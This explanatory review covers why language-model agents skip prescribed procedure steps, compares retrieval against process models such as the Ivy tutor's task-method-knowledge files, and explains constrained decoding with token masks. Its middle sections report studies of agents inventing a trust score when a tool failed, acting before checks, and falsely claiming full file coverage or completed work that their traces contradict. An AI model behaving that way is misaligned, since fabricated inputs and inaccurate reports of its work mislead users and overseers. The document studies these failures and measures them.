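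The content flagging procedure requires calling four tools in a strict order, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. The agent often skipped steps. When the tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, the agent made up a number between 0 and 100, which looked like a normal input to the later steps.

These scores are old, and the benchmark has faults. Schabert and Peters cite later results on an expanded version, in which Claude 4 Opus scored 72.4 per cent and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3 per cent. They also found a bug in the warehouse domain that made the correct procedure give the wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that the scoring program ignored the details an agent passed to a tool, and that the simulated patient-registration tool returned the right record whatever it received. An agent could therefore register a patient with the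 wrong information and still pass.

A success rate also doesn't reveal which step was missing. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, addressed this by checking each agent's trace against rules derived from a manual. They generated the rules as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 read part of a manual and wrote a scenario, such as an employee requesting a monitor that is in stock.
2. It wrote checks for that scenario. For the monitor, the trace must not contain a purchase order.
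3. Separately, it wrote a small process model of the same part of the manual, with the conditions and effects of each tool.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, searched for disagreements. It looked for traces of up to 16 calls that passed the checks but broke the process model's conditions, and for traces that obeyed the process model but failed a single check.
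5. GPT-5.4 proposed repairs, for up to five rounds.

The researchers dropped cases that still contained a conflict and inspected the rest by hand. Of 703 generated cases, 285 remained, covering six domains that included airlines, retail and cabin safety. Two descriptions can agree even if neither matches the manual, because GPT-5.4 could misread a passage the same way twice. The researchers found no instance of this in their inspection.

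Six models then attempted every task five times, which makes 8,550 runs. Between them they failed 10,895 checks:

| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call was missing or had the wrong details | 6,349 | 58% |
| An ordering rule referred to a call that never happened | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
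| The agent met none of several acceptable alternatives | 105 | 1% |

Agents were far more likely to leave a step out than to put it in the wrong place. The omissions were mostly lookups, such as checking the inventory or reading an item's details. The percentages are shares of checks, not runs, and one omission can fail several checks. The models were fairly small: four open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures show which mistakes such models make, but not how often the strongest models make them.

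### Actions taken before their checks

An agent acts before its check if it performs an operation without first finding out whether the guard condition is true. If the condition happens to be true, nothing looks wrong afterwards. *CXBench* (2026) mentions an agent that processes a customer's return without getting explicit confirmation. If the customer did want to return the item, the final record is correct, and the agent would pass a test that checks only outcomes.

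In one of Anand and colleagues' retail tasks, the condition was false. A customer wanted to swap one item in an order for another and pay the difference. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the largest of the open models, looked up the customer, the order and both items, found that the order could no longer be changed, and stopped. Two smaller models read the order and immediately tried to modify it, also in all five attempts.

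To measure this habit, Anand and colleagues counted how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. Across the five models they compared, the rate ranged from 35 to 66 per cent in the cabin-safety domain and from 0 to 8 per cent in retail. The measure is lenient. It wouldn't count the smaller models' failed swaps, because those agents had read one record before acting, even though they needed to read more.

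*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports a related pattern in simulated public services, where ten models were given folders of records for jobs such as planning hospital wards or allocating a city budget. With open prompts such as "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When the prompt asked for a short file summarising the directory, they produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs but read the records in only 50.0 per cent, so in at least 36 per cent of runs they must have produced something without reading the records.

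The inaction is harder to interpret than the unread records, because an open prompt sets no procedure for the agent to break. In about a third of those runs, the agent also said it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one. A more realistic prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", barely changed the behaviour of most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception. It worked on at least one pending problem in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten models were small or old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

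### Reports of procedures that never ran

A report is false in this sense if it describes a step or check that the recorded trace doesn't contain. The answer may still be correct, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent ran the checks. In the business-verification tasks, for example, the agents tested by Schabert and Peters reached 31 to 49 per cent of their correct answers without running the prescribed checks.

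*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) directly compared agents' reports with their traces. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the work. The files were short enough for every model to process. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

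Despite this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The study used only five scenarios, and all were designed to demand thorough reading, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

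Some false reports start from a real check but claim more than it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a software plugin only against a stand-in for the real service, then promised that the plugin would start normally. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol reporting that its final program produced the required output, although the final file differed from every version it had run. Nine of the reports examined in *AgentSWE* contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it.

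### Reasons invented to fit a conclusion

A language model can also start from a conclusion and produce a reason for it without testing whether the reason holds. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program that plans university degrees. The program had placed the course Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the researchers gave a language model the plan and the course data and asked why the course wasn't in semester 3.

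A plan with Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 would have been equally good, because the course runs in both autumn and spring, and the next course that depends on it, Programming Techniques, was in semester 4. But the model answered that the change "would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects".

The model's answer would have been sensible for a question about semester 4. Programming Techniques runs only in spring, so it would then have to wait until semester 6. A compulsory autumn course on operating systems requires either Programming Techniques or another spring course with the same prerequisite, so the operating systems course would no longer fit within the six semesters. The model gave a type of reason that often applies in degree planning, but didn't establish that it applied here.

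Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the error to a tendency to accept a question's premise. The question "why not semester 3?" implies that semester 3 is worse. Our river-puzzle learner could cause the same problem by asking, "Why can't I start by sending two prisoners?" The move is allowed, and the correct answer is to say so, but a model that accepts the premise has to make up a rule against it.

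The paper's method tests the user's suggestion before explaining it. A solver adds the suggestion to the planning problem and searches for a plan at least as good as the original. If it finds one, the suggestion works and there is nothing to justify. If it doesn't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules, and the language model writes its explanation from those. The semester-3 answer is a single example, generated with GPT-4o in March 2025, so it doesn't show how often current models make this kind of error.

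### What greater capability changes

Illegal steps have declined fastest as models have improved. Avoiding them requires keeping track of a position and working out the consequences of a move, which newer models do much better. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the number of solved tasks rose from zero to 245 in only a few model generations.

Opening a file or looking up an order requires no such skill. Every model in these studies could do it, so inability probably doesn't explain why an agent skipped the step. The agent could produce an answer that looked finished without the step, and nothing prevented it from doing so.

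Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models completed more reviews, but they found no overall effect of capability on misleading reports in either the Claude or the GPT family. Claude Sonnet 5 covered every file in 25 of 100 runs, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 did so in 47. Among incomplete reviews, 62 of Sonnet 5's 75 reports were misleading, as were 40 of Fable 5's 53. Claude Opus 5 had a lower rate, at 36 of 61.

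Training could still reduce this problem, which Smyth and colleagues suggest may come from rewarding reports of success without verifying the work. OpenAI tried to correct false claims by its earlier o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Both model families have newer versions that may behave differently.

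A model's good habits also don't reliably carry over from one domain to another. In the airline and retail tasks, Qwen3.6 always looked something up before making a change, and Anand and colleagues suggest that smaller models could learn to do the same. But in the cabin-safety tasks, Qwen3.6 made a change before looking anything up in 38 per cent of attempts. A program that blocked changes until the required lookups had returned would prevent this in any domain where someone had encoded the rule, whatever the model had learned.

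## Retrieved text compared with a process model in the prompt

A developer can try to reduce these failures by putting either passages from a textbook or manual or a process model in the prompt. Both make good answers more likely, but the language model can still depart from either.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in the prompt before the language model answers. A typical system works like this:

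1. Software cuts the source documents into passages, often a paragraph or a page long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "ship" ends up close to "boat".
3. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. A search program finds the k passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
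5. Software pastes those passages into the prompt, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from them.
6. The language model writes its answer one token at a time.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score suggests that a passage is about the same things as the question, but it doesn't show that the passage is correct or contains the answer. A passage recommending that a guard row back alone and one warning against it would probably both score well for our river-puzzle learner's question.

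Splitting documents into passages is particularly risky for procedures, since a search may return steps 1 to 3 and miss step 4. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) includes a rule that sequential steps must stay in one passage, and illustrates it with instructions for changing a tyre.

The last stage is ordinary text generation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) defines each token's probability as depending on the retrieved text, the question and the answer so far. The retrieved text changes these probabilities but doesn't remove any tokens from the model's vocabulary.

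### What a passage supplies and what it leaves open

Suppose a RAG system answers our learner from this invented passage: "One guard and one prisoner cross. The guard then rows back, and both banks are still safe." The passage supplies facts, suitable wording and a source that the learner can check. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the benefit as a change in the language model's task, from storing all the knowledge itself to finding and using information, which is easier to do reliably.

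However, the passage is about the second crossing, and our learner has made five. Although the passage is true and relevant, it would lead a careless reader to send a guard back alone now, which would leave the remaining guard in the west outnumbered.

"Both banks are still safe" describes one position and doesn't say that safety must be checked before every crossing, although a reader could guess this. The passage also doesn't show where these two crossings fall in the whole solution. If the system retrieves several passages, it will typically rank them by similarity to the question, which may not match the order of the steps.

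The passage also recommends one crossing without specifying whether others are allowed. A process model lists every transition, so anyone using it can treat an unlisted step as invalid.

A good manual can state the order, the conditions and the prohibitions in prose, and a language model may follow them well. But a program can't evaluate that prose until someone has turned it into a formal rule.

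### Errors with the right passage in the prompt

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the search missed something or the language model misused what the search found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes by checking whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a plausible answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models of that time sometimes answered wrongly even when the text was sufficient. Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it.

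Current models are much better at reading a fact from a page. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares models' answers from hand-picked pages of long documents with their answers from the top three pages of a search. When the search found all the right pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with hand-picked pages. When it missed one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower even when the search found all the right pages. In 87 per cent of such errors by Gemini models, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

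Conditions seem to be harder to preserve than single values. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), models made many errors even when given the exact medical case report that contained the answer to each question, and they often dropped a qualifier or condition. Leading general-purpose models also tended to combine several interventions, or add later ones, when the question asked for one action. In an explanation of a procedure, the equivalent errors would be a missing guard condition and an extra step.

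Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested whole procedures in *Tasks over Application Manuals*. In one task, GPT-5 had to read a hospital discharge summary and list every diagnosis code required by the official coding manual. In the other, it had to calculate the "offense level" that US federal sentencing guidelines assign to a case, a calculation that can take many dependent steps. For example, two charges with levels of 30 and 29 combine to 32 before later reductions.

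| How GPT-5 used the manual | Exactly right, diagnosis codes | Exactly right, offense level |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with one search | 1% | 7.5% |
| RAG with repeated searches | 1% | 11% |
| Browsing the manual with tools | 1% | 15.5% |

The scoring for diagnosis codes was strict, because one wrong code made the whole answer wrong and patients had nearly 13 codes on average. Human coders also disagree, and the RAG prompts included an instruction to leave out codes when unsure, so GPT-5 must have omitted some correct ones. With repeated searches, 59 per cent of the codes it gave were right, but it found only 37 per cent of those required.

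Soni and colleagues didn't separate failed searches from misused passages, so the results don't show how often GPT-5 misapplied a rule it had retrieved. They examined 50 failed attempts by the tool-using version. In 38, it had taken a wrong branch or lost consistency between steps, often while continuing sensibly from its mistake. GPT-5's stronger successors may do better, but access to a collection of relevant passages wasn't enough for GPT-5 to carry out these procedures reliably.

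### Ivy's four stages

Dass and colleagues designed Ivy to give the language model "something stronger than 'relevant text'", namely a Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model of the skill. Their published algorithm takes the learner's question, the TMK model and a language model as inputs and runs in four stages.

1. **Scope check.** Software collects the names of the top-level entries in the TMK model and prompts the language model to decide whether the question relates to them. (The main text of the paper describes this stage differently, as a comparison of embeddings against a threshold.)
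2. **Retrieval.** The language model rates how detailed the answer should be on a scale from 1 to 4. This number becomes k, and a similarity search returns the k TMK entries closest to the question.
3. **Synthesis.** The language model drafts an answer from the closest entry. For each remaining entry, it receives the question, the draft and the entry, with a prompt to improve the answer.
4. **Tidying.** A final prompt asks the language model to keep only what is pertinent to the question.

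The retrieval stage uses the same kind of search as RAG, applied to expert-written entries instead of passages, so it can also return text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. In one published example, a learner asked when the version-spaces method should make its specific rule broader. The search returned the task for doing so, with a similarity of 0.747, and its state machine, with 0.739. It also returned the task for making the general rule narrower, with 0.734, only 0.005 below the correct state machine, because texts about opposite operations use much the same words. Ivy's answer included an unnecessary but harmless paragraph about narrowing.

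Retrieving entries separately can also lose the links between them. ReturnGuardMechanism, the state machine for our learner's question, moves forward only if the arrangement is "safe", a term defined in another part of the TMK model. The algorithm has no step that follows such references, so if the search doesn't return the definition, the language model has to supply its own. That definition could be wrong, since even the course instructor got the rule slightly wrong when saying it aloud.

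Dass and colleagues write that at the synthesis stage, the language model "must" narrate only transitions that the guard conditions allow, connect them to the goal and name each operation. In their algorithm, these requirements can reach the language model only as text in a prompt, and no program evaluates the guard conditions. The algorithm also has no separate input for the learner's position, so the language model must infer it from the question. In their 2025 paper on an early version of Ivy, Dass and colleagues acknowledged that it struggled with questions about specific problem instances. Our learner asks such a question after five crossings.

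The 2025 paper also measured how closely that version kept to its TMK files. The researchers ran 30 test questions five times each and used language models to judge the results, with people auditing a sample. Ivy used the right files for 90 per cent of the relevant questions. On average, 83 per cent of a draft's content came directly from the files. The language model added the rest, most of which elaborated logically on the files and wasn't factually wrong.

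About 72 per cent of the draft's content survived the tidying stage. Some loss is reasonable, since a learner doesn't want every detail. But a guard condition is easy to mistake for an unnecessary detail, and no later step would detect that it was missing. Errors can also persist through the synthesis stage, because each prompt builds on the previous draft. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that act as agents, describes the same danger when a system uses its own earlier text as context for further searches or reasoning.

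If the scope check rejects a question, the algorithm sends it to an ordinary RAG system called RAG-GPT, which answers without the process model. Georgia Tech's *Ivy*, a web page about the project, describes a similar arrangement in which out-of-scope questions go to an assistant named Jill Watson. *Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning* (Reddig, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes Jill Watson as a RAG system that uses instructor-approved materials. Sending out-of-scope questions to a RAG system is sensible when the question is about a deadline. But if the check wrongly rejects a question about the river puzzle, the learner gets an explanation that isn't based on a process model.

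### Supplying information and excluding outputs

A process model in a prompt gives the language model information, just as a retrieved passage does. That information may be much better suited to the question, but it is still a soft constraint because the language model can produce outputs that break the process model's rules. A hard constraint would require software that excludes those outputs.

Suppose the language model recommends sending the guard back alone in 20 per cent of its answers, and adding ReturnGuardMechanism to the prompt reduces this to 1 per cent. Out of a thousand learners who asked the question, about ten would still get the illegal move. A program that simulated each recommended crossing and withheld the illegal ones would prevent any learner from getting it.

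This gives process models an advantage over passages even in a system like Ivy, because a developer could later add such a check using the same file. The published version of Ivy has no such check, so the claim that its logic "cannot drift" depends on the language model following the prompt.

### Ivy's evaluation

Dass and colleagues wrote 20 questions, five on each of four skills from the AI course, and put them to four systems. All four used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model from 2024:

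- **Standard GPT** had no course material.
- **RAG-GPT** retrieved passages from transcripts of the course videos.
- **Ivy with TMK-Basic** used the earlier, looser process models.
- **Ivy with TMK-Structured** used the newer ones, with explicit state machines.

For each skill, the person who had built the TMK model judged whether each answer was correct and scored three of its features from 0 to 2. The causal score measured whether the answer made steps depend on conditions, the goal score whether it linked steps to purposes, and the decomposition score whether it divided the problem into parts. A feature scored 0 if it was absent or its logic was wrong, 1 if it was vague, and 2 if it was explicit and specific.

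| System | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Causal | Goal | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy with TMK-Structured | 13 | 3 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Ivy with TMK-Basic | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| RAG-GPT | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Standard GPT | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Both versions of Ivy gave nearly twice as many correct answers as RAG-GPT. This is encouraging, but the test had only 20 questions. If the two systems were equally good and every answer were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Ivy and standard GPT gives about 0.3 per cent, so that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

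The explicit state machines didn't increase the number of correct answers. TMK-Structured and TMK-Basic each had 13, but TMK-Structured made four outright errors and TMK-Basic made two. That difference is too small to show that the state machines did harm. But if they had kept the logic from drifting, one would expect TMK-Structured to make fewer errors than TMK-Basic.

This result also suggests a different explanation for Ivy's lead over RAG-GPT. Ivy received concise, expert-written notes for each skill, while RAG-GPT received transcripts of speech. Ivy also prompted the language model up to seven times for each answer, counting the scope check and the length rating. Either difference could improve correctness without any formal constraint. A fairer test would give RAG-GPT the content of the TMK models rewritten as ordinary prose, and as many drafts as Ivy.

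TMK-Structured scored best on all three structural features. Its lead over RAG-GPT was largest for decomposition, at 1.50 to 0.70, and small for causal structure, at 1.60 to 1.40. The decomposition result is plausible because the TMK format records decomposition explicitly. But this also means that answers earned points under the rubric for displaying what the format contains.

Dass and colleagues report that these averages cover only fully correct answers, but standard GPT had three of those, and three whole-number scores can't average 0.70 or 0.60. The printed figures fit averages over 10 questions for causal structure, 12 for goals and 10 for decomposition. The experts had marked which features each question required, so each average most likely covers all the questions that required that feature, whether or not the answers were correct.

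If so, TMK-Structured beat TMK-Basic by one point in total on causal structure, two on goals and two on decomposition. A rater could produce these differences by changing five marks. If the paper's description is right instead, each system's average covers a different set of answers, and a system could raise its average by failing the harder questions. Either way, the table is weak evidence that state machines improve on looser process models, though the gap in decomposition between Ivy and RAG-GPT is large.

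All seven raters belonged to the Ivy team. Only one expert judged correctness for each skill, so the study couldn't measure whether experts agreed. The other raters were developers who knew the TMK format but hadn't built the model in question, and the researchers used them as stand-ins for novices. Their agreement with the experts about where an answer should mention goals was almost as high for RAG-GPT (0.830 out of 1) as for TMK-Structured (0.843). Raters can also recognize some of Ivy's answers by their wording, since few other systems would mention a state called RG_S0.

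The 2025 paper had reached a similar result with 30 questions. Seven members of the development team compared Ivy's answers with those of a RAG system without being told which was which. In 140 comparisons, Ivy received 115 votes and the RAG system 75; raters could choose both or neither. This supports the idea that Ivy's answers are better, but the team was again judging answers to its own questions.

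### Stronger models and real learners

GPT-4o-mini may be a poor guide to how well a language model can follow a process model. *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step of a model's reasoning against the text it was given, classes 58.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's steps as unfaithful. This was the worst rate in its test, compared with 30.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model might follow a TMK model far more closely, but it might also make better use of transcripts, so Ivy's lead over RAG could grow or shrink.

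No one appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with a stronger model. The nearest test is in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (Goh, Kos and Goel, 2026), which used Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, and replaced the plain-English rules in the prompt with a TMK model of the same rules. A plan counted as correct only if every step was right. The classic version of the problems used ordinary words for the actions, the "mystery" version used misleading ones, such as "attack" for "pick up", and the random version used meaningless strings.

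| Version | Rules in the prompt | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Plain English | 35.5% | 56.7% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Classic | TMK model | 45.3% | 57.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Mystery | Plain English | 0% | 19.1% | 74.3% | 98.1% |
| Mystery | TMK model | 5.5% | 16.8% | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Random | Plain English | 0.8% | 9.3% | 31.5% | 92.5% |
| Random | TMK model | 4.8% | 27.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |

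The format of the rules evidently matters. With the TMK model in the prompt, o1's score on the random version rose from mostly failing to nearly perfect. Goh and colleagues suggest that the code-like format leads the model to manipulate symbols instead of relying on what the words mean, but they didn't test this explanation directly. They also made their program more forgiving of stray words in answers to the random version, which could account for part of the gain if they didn't do the same for the plain-English scores.

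The results also fit the idea of a soft constraint. The TMK model usually helped, but it slightly lowered o1-mini's score on the mystery version, and no model reached 100 per cent. Even GPT-5, with the complete rules in its prompt, got 1 per cent of the random problems wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a puzzle, and newer models may do better. But the experiment scored the models' plans, so a model could have received full marks while giving bad reasons for its moves.

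Ivy now uses a newer model, GPT-5 nano. In a study mainly about a later version of Ivy that models learners' mistakes, Jin and colleagues had raters score the ordinary version's feedback on 38 quiz answers, and the feedback averaged 1.42 out of 2 for accuracy. This doesn't show whether the upgrade helped, because the questions and rating task differed from those in the earlier evaluation and the study didn't include a RAG system for comparison. A larger repeat of the earlier evaluation should now be easier to run, because Elshabrawy and colleagues have used TMK models as a reference for writing and validating test questions, and Dass and colleagues have produced 23 TMK models that cover the whole course.

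None of these studies measured whether learners understood a procedure better or solved more problems after using Ivy. Learners may not like the explicit structure that the experts rewarded. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research on Ivy in which experts generally preferred procedural explanations, while novices tended to prefer more conversational answers based on unstructured text. But preference is a poor measure of learning. As Goh and colleagues point out, novices also tend to dislike worked examples, which teach them very effectively.

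## Masking tokens so that only permitted text can be generated

Constrained decoding rules out some answers, whereas a process model in the prompt only makes some more likely than others. Before the language model adds each token, software removes every token that would break a formal rule, and the next token comes from those that remain. This hard constraint covers only what a formal rule about text can express.

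### The masking rule

At each step, the software builds a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for each forbidden one. It multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the matching entry in the mask, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

q(v | x) = m(v) · P(v | x) / Σ m(w) · P(w | x)

Here x is the text so far, v is a candidate token, P is the model's own probability, m is the mask and q is the new probability. The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

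In the earlier example, the text so far was "Send a guard back", and the model gave "with" a probability of 0.7, "alone" 0.2, and all other tokens together 0.1. If the mask forbids "alone", its probability falls to 0, so the software can never pick it. The probability of "with" rises to 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.125.

The token "by" would still be available, and the model could go on to write "by himself". Banning a word leaves its paraphrases available, so a developer who wants to exclude a step usually specifies which texts are permitted and forbids everything else. Computer scientists call a set of permitted texts a formal language. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of the mask, under which a token is valid if some continuation after it would complete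 a text in the language.

### From a pattern to a table of allowed tokens

Building the mask by testing every token at every step is slow, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000. *Efficient Guided Generation for LLMs* (Willard and Louf, 2023) shows how to do most of the computation in advance when the rule is a regular expression, a compact formula for a set of strings. For example, `19\d\d` stands for "19" followed by any two digits.

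Any regular expression can be turned into a finite automaton, a state machine that reads text one character at a time and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. The automaton for `19\d\d` has one state for each stage of writing the year. Before generation starts, the software takes each token and each state, feeds the token's characters to the automaton from that state, and records whether they all go through. The result is an index from states to allowed tokens. For a toy vocabulary of "1", "9", "5", "19", "52" and "the", it looks like this:

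| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1", "19" |
| "1" | "9" |
| "19" | "1", "9", "5", "19", "52" |
| "19" and one digit | "1", "9", "5" |
| A complete year | Only the token that ends the text |

During generation, the software tracks the current state and looks up its row. The average lookup time doesn't grow with the size of the vocabulary.

Willard and Louf asked a small version of GPT-2 when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, the model generated "about 1895" followed by rambling text. With a mask that permitted only years beginning with 19, it generated "1952". Chomsky was born in 1928, so the masked answer was well formed but wrong.

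Tokens rarely line up with the units of a formal rule. A single token might contain the end of a variable name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, handle this by representing the vocabulary as a second machine that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Standard algorithms can combine that machine with the automaton for the rule into a single automaton that reads tokens directly. Their system compiled rules about 7,000 times faster than the earlier method.

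### Nested text and speed

A finite automaton can't check text with unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, because it would need a separate state for every depth. A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. It adds an entry for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. In Willard and Louf's extension, the index depends on the top of the stack as well as the state.

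Process models can nest in the same way, as TMK models do with tasks and subtasks. If an explanation opened a heading for each subtask and closed it when the subtask ended, a stack could ensure that every heading was closed in the right order. A finite automaton is enough if the model has a fixed number of levels, but a task that can contain itself needs a stack.

Grammars are slower to enforce than regular expressions because the validity of a token can depend on entries deep in the parser's stack. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that earlier tools either took more than a second per token or needed more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. The paper's own tool, GreatGramma, prepared grammars about 18 times faster than comparable tools and took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

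Li and colleagues removed most of the remaining delay. For each token, they build an automaton that reads the stack and accepts the stack if the token can come next. They then merge these automata into one that sorts stacks into classes, each with a stored mask, so the software reads the stack only once per step. For Java code and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, GreatGramma took about 21 milliseconds per token, the fastest competing method took 1.4 milliseconds, and the new method took 0.0024 milliseconds. Complex grammars can still take a long time to prepare, but developers can share the results, and text generation then runs at nearly normal speed.

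### Compiling the river puzzle

No published system appears to compile a TMK model into a mask, but the river puzzle is small enough to show how it would work. The automaton reads the names of steps, such as "two guards west" or "one guard and one prisoner east". A program can build it as follows:

1. Start with the arrangement in which everyone is in the east with the boat.
2. For each of the five possible boatloads, calculate the new head counts and test the guard condition.
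3. If the condition holds, add a transition to the new arrangement and label it with the name of the step.
4. Repeat this for every new arrangement, but stop at the goal.
5. Convert the step names into tokens and build the index.

The automaton has 15 states and 30 transitions before the conversion to tokens. (There are 16 reachable arrangements, but one of them, a lone prisoner in the east with the boat, arises only if somebody rows back after everyone has crossed.) Here are some of its rows:

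| People in the east | Boat | Permitted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 guards, 3 prisoners | East | One prisoner west, two prisoners west, or one of each west |
| 3 guards, 1 prisoner | East | One prisoner west, or two guards west |
| 1 guard, 1 prisoner | West | Two guards east, or one of each east |
| 2 guards, 2 prisoners | East | Two guards west, or one of each west |
| Nobody | West | None: the text may end |

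The third row is our learner's position. If the software starts the automaton there, the language model can't generate "one guard east" as the next step. The software has to know the learner's position, because the mask enforces the steps for whichever state the automaton starts from.

A list of step names isn't an explanation, so the developer also needs somewhere to put the reasons. Koo and colleagues' system has wildcards for free text. One of their examples is a pattern for the word "Summary:" followed by three to five bullet points, each containing any text without a line break. An explanation of a crossing could have a similar pattern:

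- **Step:** a step name that the automaton permits
- **Reason:** any text up to the end of the line

The mask fully controls the step field but barely constrains the reason field. The model can't generate a step that sends a guard back alone, but it can generate "one guard and one prisoner east, because the boat cannot cross with fewer than two people", which gives a false reason for a permitted step. The reason field could also contain "sending the guard alone would be quicker", which recommends the illegal move that the mask has just excluded.

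The order of the fields also matters. If the reason comes first, the model may argue for sending the guard alone, and the mask will then force it to name a different step. Putting the step first at least lets the model write a reason for the step it has named.

The developer could also restrict the reasons by replacing the free text with a menu of sentences that state each step's guard condition or goal, such as "Both banks stay safe" and "This gets a guard back to the east bank." Every reason would then be a valid justification, but someone would have to write or check each sentence, and learners would get stock phrases much like AskJill's stored answers. A mask can therefore make the logic of an explanation rigid by making its wording rigid. Dass and colleagues claim that the wording stays flexible, but a mask that allows flexible wording doesn't control the reasons.

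### Conditions that depend on data

Giving each arrangement of people its own state works for the puzzle, but this approach quickly becomes impractical for larger amounts of data.

Suppose an insurer may pay a claim only if the amount doesn't exceed the policy's limit, and both figures appear in the text as whole numbers below 100,000. After reading the limit, a deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state, needs 100,000 different states, one for each possible limit, because each limit permits a different set of amounts. If the procedure also depends on a second independent number with the same range, there are 10 billion combinations. A limit that is the same for every policy would be much easier to handle, since the developer could build it into the pattern.

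Combinations of yes-or-no facts cause similar growth. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function with inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, which is valid if both xᵢ and yᵢ are present for at least one i. An insurance procedure might likewise accept any one of several pairs of documents. If the x documents come first, a deterministic automaton has to distinguish every combination of them, which means more than a million combinations for 20 documents.

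A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several possibilities at once, avoids this explosion because its size grows only in proportion to n. For automata that read characters, Dang and colleagues needed about 8,000 states for a nondeterministic automaton and 57,000 for a deterministic one to represent a grammar of database queries. When the automata read tokens, the nondeterministic one had about 32,000 states, and the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one.

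The alternative is to keep the data outside the automaton, which then needs no states for the numbers. A separate program looks up the claim and the limit, evaluates the guard condition, and signals to the masking software whether "pay the claim" is currently a permitted step. This is usually more practical for real procedures, because the relevant facts are in a database and not in the text. The result depends on whether the program reads the right record and the record is true.

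### What the mask guarantees

If generation finishes, the text belongs to the formal language that the mask enforces, whatever the language model or prompt. This does not guarantee that the formal language describes the real procedure.

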